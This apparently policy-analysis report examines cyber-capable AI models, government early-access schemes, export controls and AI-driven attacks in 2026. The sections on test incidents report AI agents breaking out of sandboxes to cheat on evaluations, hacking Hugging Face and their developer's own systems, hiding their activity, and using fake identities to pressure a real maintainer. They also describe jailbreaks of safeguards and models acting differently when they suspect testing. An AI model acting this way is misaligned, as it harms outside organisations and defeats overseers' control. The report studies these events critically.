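By June OpenAI was also arguing that models found flaws faster than people could repair them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) described this as a shift in how the company talked about security. If repair is the bottleneck, more people need the tools. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the new code in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied. OpenAI's Codex Security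 tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. In a five-day trial of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme to help open-source maintainers, researchers found hundreds of issues for review and maintainers merged dozens of patches.

Although these figures come from OpenAI, they are decent evidence that wide access to AI tools gets flaws repaired. They are weaker evidence for wide access to the most permissive models, because OpenAI credited most of this work to GPT-5.5 and Codex Security and recommended GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access to most defenders even after the June release. Specialists have the clearest need for a Cyber model. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort.

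Anthropic's case depends on a few organisations being able to protect many others. Most of the world runs a handful of operating systems and browsers. When Apple, Google or Microsoft repairs a flaw in one of them, the update protects even people who have never heard of the model. Giving access to a small group that includes those companies can therefore provide much of the protection while exposing the model to very few people. The patched flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are good examples.

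A narrow release also limits what can go wrong, because each new account adds a login that could be stolen and a person who might misuse the model. Vetting establishes who users are at the start, but not what they will do a year later. Closing an account doesn't remove any exploits the user has already made. The safeguard tests strengthen the case for a narrow release, since testers got through GPT-5.5's defences in six hours and GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes attacked off-limits systems with no malicious user involved. Anthropic had said that wider release of such models should wait for better safeguards, and evidence like this would justify waiting.

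The shortage of people to fix flaws can also count in Anthropic's favour. If maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, giving thousands more people a powerful bug-finder adds to the list of known but unfixed flaws. Someone may leak the list, or an attacker may find the same flaws independently. To address this, OpenAI pays experts to check reports and write patches before maintainers receive them, but this helps only the projects that take part.

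The main weakness of limiting access to a small group is that the group's head start may be short. Anthropic's group had about three weeks. Anthropic also left out some organizations, including CISA for a time. The main weakness of OpenAI's approach is that outsiders can't see how well the vetting works. The most direct test would be the number of vetted users OpenAI has caught misusing the models, but its announcements of the May, June and August models don't give that number.

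Much of the disagreement disappears when the access levels are considered separately. The evidence for broad access is strongest for a model like GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, which helps with ordinary defensive work and refuses to attack live targets. Limiting access to a small group is best supported for models that can produce hundreds of working exploits. The companies have moved roughly in this direction. Riley reported that in October Anthropic rebuilt its verification programme around three levels of access. Google gave vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model first and, according to Shao, without its cyber guardrails. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and by default accepted automated requests only from approved networks, but it planned to give the model to every Red customer within weeks.

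## AI-driven hacking observed outside the tests

The government tested the model out of concern that capable models would help people break into computers. By December 2026 investigators had documented real attacks in which AI did much of the hacking. AI agents had also attacked outside companies during tests, although nobody had told them to, and defenders were using AI to find record numbers of software flaws. These events need separate treatment because a criminal who misuses a model has got past the vetting of users and the model's refusals, or has found a model with neither, while an agent that attacks outsiders during a test may have an honest and fully authorised user.

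### Attacks by criminals and governments

In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had aimed it at roughly 30 targets worldwide, and that the AI carried out attacks as well as giving advice. According to Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, AI reportedly did 80–90% of the work, but people were still involved. By November 2025 attackers were also using malware that relies on AI to change its behaviour while it runs, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025).

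On 11 May 2026, four days after OpenAI opened the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit got past two-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone) in a popular administration tool, but only for someone who already had a valid password. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the software's developer about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

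Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Google based this on the structure and content of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google also noted that the flaw was a logic error, a kind that language models are good at noticing and traditional scanners tend to miss. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

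The attackers Google observed that spring mainly used AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. The model did work the hackers would have struggled to do by hand, but they still decided what to do with the results.

A later attack required less human involvement. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours, handling errors and changing network addresses without an operator. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covered the case in September. At that time, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. One China-linked espionage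 group had tried to get Gemini to design a system for automated intrusions, but got no further than trying to build it.

Google reported a fully automated attack on 16 November. It had found an exposed server running a system it called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. The system monitors patches to popular web software, identifies the flaw each one fixes, then writes an exploit and runs it. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google named no group or state, and inferred from Russian comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

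"Fully automated" refers to the path from a new patch to a working attack. People still built the system and connected it to the models, and a comment in a configuration file called it a pilot. The system attacked flaws that software makers had already fixed, so it mainly threatened organisations that were slow to update. That is far below OpenAI's threshold for Critical capability, which concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

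Google stressed that the attackers got in by familiar means, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. UK AISI had planted much the same weaknesses in its simulated company network, so the real attacks support its choice of test. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's analysts as saying that the new attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and reports that they leave traces that make them easier to catch. This supports Irregular's finding that models are poor at staying hidden. Google expected the tools to become stealthier and less dependent on people.

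### ARTEX and the models behind it

Markovic said the tool that had drawn the most attention was ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to run penetration tests. The user describes a goal in plain language, and the agents carry out the steps with little further help. A developer published it in July 2026 for authorised testing, and attackers were using it by August.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes intrusions that took under three hours from target selection to privileged access. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once. In South Korea, attackers used it to steal about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions.

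Another of the FBI's figures is less certain. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI wrote that a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service had enabled access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. The text reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins to those accounts. The FBI probably corrected itself, so it is safer to claim only that sign-ins were attempted.

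ARTEX has no AI model of its own but can connect to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and several Chinese or downloadable ones. On the attackers' copies that researchers examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were cheap and capable enough, and showed no guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing. But researchers can examine only the copies they find, and more careful attackers may prefer other models.

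Attackers evidently did not need anything like GPT-5.5-Cyber to do serious harm. This supports OpenAI's argument for wide access, since defenders face criminals who already have usable tools. But the same pattern would appear if refusals, vetting and monitoring were keeping most criminals on weaker models. The ARTEX cases don't show which explanation matters more, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done with a stronger model.

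The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remained available. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet. On 5 December the FBI issued a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). It describes ARTEX as one example of a wider shift and lists government and law enforcement among the targets since October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, and the models it named in November are ordinary commercial and downloadable ones.

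The first alert came out during a series of large American outages, including a Microsoft 365 failure and a nationwide halt to flights. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence that ARTEX caused any of them.

Criminals also use closed models through other people's accounts. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reported that Google saw average prices for stolen AI accounts more than double during 2026. Buyers wanted accounts for Gemini, Claude and various coding tools. This demand makes OpenAI's login rules for Trusted Access look sensible. Other attackers avoid the companies' monitoring by running downloadable models. SiliconANGLE described suspected China-linked hackers who did this inside cloud systems they had broken into.

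### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

OpenAI's agents did more damage than any others being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could find known vulnerabilities. The agents tried to cheat. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they reached the internet through a flaw in the software that confined them, then looked for the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

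The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised these details from OpenAI's August technical report. At the same time, the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) noted that some agents worked together and some tried to conceal their activity.

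ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported at the end of July that the agents had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI had first said, and had entered customers' systems on other AI hosting services. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Cyber restraint training that addressed this kind of behaviour.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing and then refused to give details (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI answered that the complaint "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). The figure is hard to interpret because a loss of control could be anything from a harmless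 slip to another attack like the Hugging Face one.

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, the earliest from April (Fortune, 2026). In these incidents, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model each gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. Irregular was running the tests for Anthropic, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

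The title of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, goes too far, because no working barrier contained the models. They were solving capture-the-flag puzzles and had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believed this would have mistaken a real company's server for part of the puzzle. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier first, which makes their behaviour harder to excuse.

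Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the incidents occurred in six runs. That is about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. Most of those runs may have offered no real opportunity to attack an outsider, so this rate is a poor measure of how often Claude would do so when it had the chance.

Anthropic promised more real-time monitoring and stronger barriers around its own and its partners' test environments. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* pointed out that it did not commit to cutting the tests off completely from outside networks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training, but it is a database entry with an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence that the halt took place. Around the same time, Meta disclosed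 that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### A government test that reached real people

Of these incidents, the one at UK AISI occurred in testing most like CAISI's. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in one of the institute's hacking tests tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The models were Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that customers could not buy (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI knew of no resulting harm.

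Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of UK AISI's 122 runs of the test, or about 8%. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. This rate is far higher than the one Anthropic found in its own records, but the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Willison (2026) noted that the models' safety filters were also off.

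In October UK AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it frequently said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Mythos 5 had therefore not simply mistaken a real person for a simulated one in this scenario. The finding also weakens that explanation for Anthropic's earlier incidents, one of which involved the same model. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may appear only when they think they are in a test.

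In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating all these incidents as one. He said that OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and UK AISI had allowed access on purpose, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn defended UK AISI's experiment as good science, but agreed that monitoring should have been running from the start.

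UK AISI said it would add real-time monitoring and finer control over what agents can reach on the network. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that by early August UK AISI had also scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. CAISI needs the same precautions because it too tests models whose developers have removed safeguards. Turning off a hacking model's refusals lets evaluators find out what it can do, but it also removes one protection for people outside the test.

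### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Defenders' use of AI is clearest in the number of flaws they report. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

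If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4% while the total doubles, the number exploited also doubles. That is about 1,400 out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate in 2025. Attackers may also start exploiting some of this year's flaws later. But many of the extra flaws were already in the software, and finding them gives defenders a chance to act first.

Large companies can fix flaws quickly. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, and credited language models for the volume. Microsoft has staff to write the repairs and a system to send them to customers, which a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program usually lacks.

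In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Infosecurity Magazine covered VulnCheck's critical review in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The true share of fixed flaws may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger had not yet recorded. Even so, thousands of known flaws apparently remained unfixed.

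A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and exploit_agent was built to use that information before organisations installed the update. A month with 1,400 fixes therefore gives attackers 1,400 new leads against customers who haven't installed them. Defenders also have to sort real threats from false ones. On 21 October, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

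### Whether AI caused the increase

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, Otto reported, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If such flaws came to light independently at an average rate of λ = 11 a month, the probability of seeing 22 or more in a given month would be

P(X ≥ 22) = 1 − Σ e^(−11) 11^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to 21,

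which is about 0.2%. The real probability is somewhat higher, because one campaign may use several flaws and because August stands out only after the fact.

A real increase could still have causes other than attackers using AI. Defenders who search with AI may catch attacks that nobody would have noticed in 2025. Attackers may also have rushed to use flaws they had been saving, before defenders could find and fix them. There is no similar world without capable models to compare against. Individual cases are better evidence, because Google and the FBI could examine what the AI did in each one.

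Those cases are not a representative sample. Fast, noisy attacks are the easiest to find, so they are probably overrepresented. Anthropic's incidents show that attacks can go unnoticed. According to Chan's headline, two of the three organisations that Claude hacked did not know about it, and Anthropic itself found the incidents up to three months later. The published cases are therefore a minimum count and can't be used to estimate how common AI-driven attacks are.

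Google, which sells security services, and Anthropic, which sells AI models, also choose which cases to publish, and publishing an alarming case can make them look vigilant. That is a reason to wait for a second source before accepting a claimed "first", but not to dismiss the attacks. In its alerts, the FBI has similarly concluded that hacking is becoming more automated.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber in the field

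No reliable public source links GPT-5.5-Cyber to an attack. The FBI listed OpenAI's GPT models among those that ARTEX can use but did not give versions, and neither Otto nor Markovic named the models connected to exploit_agent. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model were involved in the Hugging Face attack.

This is only weak evidence that nobody misused GPT-5.5-Cyber. An investigator can sometimes tell from an exploit's comments and formatting that a model wrote it, but these would hardly distinguish GPT-5.5-Cyber from GPT-5.5. OpenAI is much better placed to know, because it can check its logs and knows which accounts had access.

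Evidence that the model helped defenders is thin too. OpenAI promised a technical account of the early trials it mentioned in May but does not appear to have published one. Its later figures on repaired code mostly concern GPT-5.5 and Codex Security. To show what the Cyber version added, OpenAI would have to report how many flaws vetted users found and fixed with it but could not have found and fixed with GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access.

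## What the government did with early access

Early access helps the government only if it improves officials' decisions. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration designed a review scheme for models that are good at hacking, forced Anthropic to withdraw two such models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. It published no test results to explain these decisions, so outsiders have to judge from the timing and the companies' statements whether testing made a difference.

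### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, after postponing a signing planned for 21 May. The final version cut the proposed window for early government access to 30 days.

Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability, set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next.

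The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, after consulting White House advisers and CISA. Trump did not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out. Ordinary GPT-5.5 and the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber would probably fall on the same side of a threshold based on ability alone, but the more capable June version could meet a threshold that GPT-5.5 did not. The threshold is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these models would meet it.

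The 30 days are a maximum, and they run before the developer releases the model to trusted partners. Trump's order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last before public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not use it to hold officials to the 30-day limit in court. Under these terms, the government's period of early access to GPT-5.5-Cyber would probably have ended before the preview of 7 May, because the preview's vetted users were much like trusted partners.

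Trump expressly stated that the section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But he left the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models. The order settled part of that fight in the NSA's favour, at least on hacking.

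The government also wanted to use these models. Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Three days later he issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff, as the Congressional Research Service noted. The NSA therefore has to judge how dangerous a model is while its own staff have reason to want to use it.

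No public evidence links the order to a particular test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, says the company had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach. That work therefore began around 21 April, two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. CAISI and the NSA both had the model in late April, and their tests may have persuaded officials that the danger was real, but so could Anthropic's own description of the model or UK AISI's published results.

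### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed many cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

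On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's lawsuit for government records.

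The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department based the controls on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not one. Mayer Brown accepted that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but found no precedent for a licence rule covering every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the rule.

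According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about the bypass, because a more determined user might get worse results with the same technique. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed none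 of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. But it also described the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, so officials had some reason to be cautious.

Government testing had not prevented the dispute. Anthropic wrote that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. The company had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably be found. Officials apparently had no agreed way to decide whether a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a product.

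Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because it was essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. The proposal has no rule for combining the scores, so it would not have settled the June case by itself.

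Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests.

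According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its assessment. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought the safeguards in place when the department acted were strong, which fits Transformer's report that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision to block the models. The tests may have influenced the decision to restore them more, but Lutnick's account was much vaguer. He wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

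### Why OpenAI's upgrade met no such order

OpenAI released its more capable version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* contrasted the two cases but could not establish why OpenAI was able to go ahead. The White House and OpenAI did not respond to Axios' questions.

| Model | Who could use it at launch | Known government action |
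|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public, with strong cyber safeguards | Export controls from 12 to 30 June |
| Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners | Same controls, eased for trusted partners on 26 June |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June version | Vetted defenders | None |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | Request to limit the first release |

Officials may have thought Anthropic's models more capable, which could explain part of the contrast. GPT-5.5-Cyber's slightly higher CyberGym score does not rule this out, because that test covers only known flaws. Anthropic's advantage had been in building exploits. On CAISI's ExploitBench tests, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. If the June upgrade raised GPT-5.5's odds of success there by as much as it did on ExploitGym, its new score would be about 56%, level with Mythos Preview and perhaps still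 behind Mythos 5. This estimate is very rough because the two tests differ.

Access explains more, because anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and only its safeguards stood between an attacker and the underlying model. GPT-5.5-Cyber was available only to people OpenAI had vetted. The way the controls ended also points to access. Officials cleared Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group four days before they cleared Fable 5 for the public. But access does not explain why the original order covered Mythos 5, which had never been generally available. The department may have included it because the two shared an underlying model.

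The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks over limits on military use broke down. Axios mentioned reports that personality clashes contributed to the export order. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped reduce friction by taking a hands-off role. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and they are about equally consistent with a hostile decision and with a security decision that was handled badly. The government lifted the controls while its dispute with Anthropic continued, and it also restrained OpenAI that month, so the dispute can't be the whole explanation.

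Both companies' models had been jailbroken. UK AISI had got through the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, which was open to the public, but the US government is not known to have restricted that model. The government may have treated the companies differently because Amazon's complaint went to senior officials, while UK AISI's finding went to OpenAI as part of ordinary testing. GPT-5.5 was also a weaker model than Fable 5.

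The most likely explanation is a specific complaint about a very capable model that the public could use. Bad relations may have made officials quicker to act and less willing to talk first. There is no record of a government test showing that GPT-5.5-Cyber was safer.

### What "voluntary" meant for GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted partners. OpenAI had shown the government what the new models could do, and officials then asked it to start with a limited release. Mayer Brown, without naming OpenAI, quoted its description of the first users as a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

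OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether officials only saw the list or could also remove names from it. Wingrove and Metz reported that the US government had approved the partners. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that officials approved access case by case. If either report is right, the government could veto OpenAI's first customers before the voluntary framework existed.

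OpenAI had no published legal duty to agree. But the Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's models offline with almost no warning, and OpenAI could expect the same if it refused. Yicai reported that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement a system of soft compliance. In Ji's view, companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

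The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, treated the case as proof that the June order had created an involuntary licensing system in practice. That overstates what happened, because a licensing system would normally apply to every comparable product, and OpenAI had released the upgraded GPT-5.5-Cyber four days earlier with no announced restriction. Officials may have approved that release privately, but the public evidence suggests that they intervened when a particular model worried them, which gives developers less certainty than a licensing system would.

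OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and made GPT-5.6 widely available in July, so the restricted stage lasted five weeks at most. During that time, OpenAI worked with the administration on the new framework and on a repeatable process for later releases. OpenAI has not said what satisfied officials, and officials have published no finding on the model. OpenAI's safety documentation credited UK AISI, but not CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities.

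Early access most plausibly changed a decision in the case of GPT-5.6. Officials saw the model before release and could ask for a delay, which is a milder step than recalling a product already in use. This offers an innocent explanation for why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request, but only a partial one, because the government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and did not publicly object then.

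### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). On 4 August representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review it. 高 noted that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so calling the framework "finalised" may be too strong.

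The framework's known contents mostly follow the order. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) expected it to include rules on government access to models up to 30 days before release, with protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and against insider leaks.

Advisers told the companies that the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and this leaves a large gap in a scheme about hacking. If UK AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones holds, they will match the abilities of the first covered models within about half a year. However, many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers might not have volunteered anyway.

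The order did not require the White House to publish the framework, and officials decided not to, although they acknowledged that it was unclassified. Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It asked for the procedures, the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. A week later, more than 25 organisations from the left and right called for publication in a letter. According to Semafor, they wrote that explaining the review process was a "fundamental responsibility" of government.

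CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, said it was still unpublished on 13 October and called the scheme de facto licensing. The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the records in September, but by early November it had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

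Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to stay just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities American officials fear most. These reasons hardly apply to the rules of procedure, which the White House has already shown to the companies under review.

Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access, which would hurt outsiders as well as the institute, because it has produced much of the best public evidence on these models. UK AISI has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that any ban is not total, though it may have tested the model only after release.

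It is unclear which models have gone through the review. Protect Democracy alleged that the government applies the framework again to each new release, but it did so "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. No developer is publicly known to have changed or delayed a model because of a result under the framework.

### Voluntary or binding

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that models change within months, while laws take years. They also expect a willing company to give more help than a statute could require. OpenAI's record before June supports this, since the company gave CAISI a reduced-refusal version of GPT-5.5 and quickly fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws without any known threat. Anthropic's promises of staff and computing power are weaker evidence, because it announced them on the day the government lifted the export controls.

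The Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary testing could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Cooperation is also least certain when a test goes badly and a company would lose the most by delaying its release.

Anthropic objected to the order of 12 June but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June case is a good argument for such a process, because a law could have required officials to state their evidence, hear the company's answer and compare the jailbreak with what other models could already do. CAISI had the skills to make that comparison before the department acted, and doing so might have spared users more than two weeks without the models.

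But the Commerce Department was already using binding law in June. That law let it act quickly without requiring it to explain itself, so the benefit Anthropic describes would have to come from the procedure rather than from legal force. Congress would have to leave the choice of tests to evaluators, since hacking benchmarks go out of date quickly. Mandatory reviews would also need many more staff than CAISI can afford.

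Other companies want something in between. Yicai reported that OpenAI favours a single federal standard to replace differing state laws. Lehane suggested getting large states to pass similar laws first so that Congress could adopt the result. Google proposed an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary safety audits. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong.

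Some critics distrust any government control over the release of AI models. A large company can pay lawyers and security staff to handle a review, while a small one may not know what officials expect. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The choice of trusted partners can also favour large firms, because organisations that get a model first can repair their systems and build products before their competitors.

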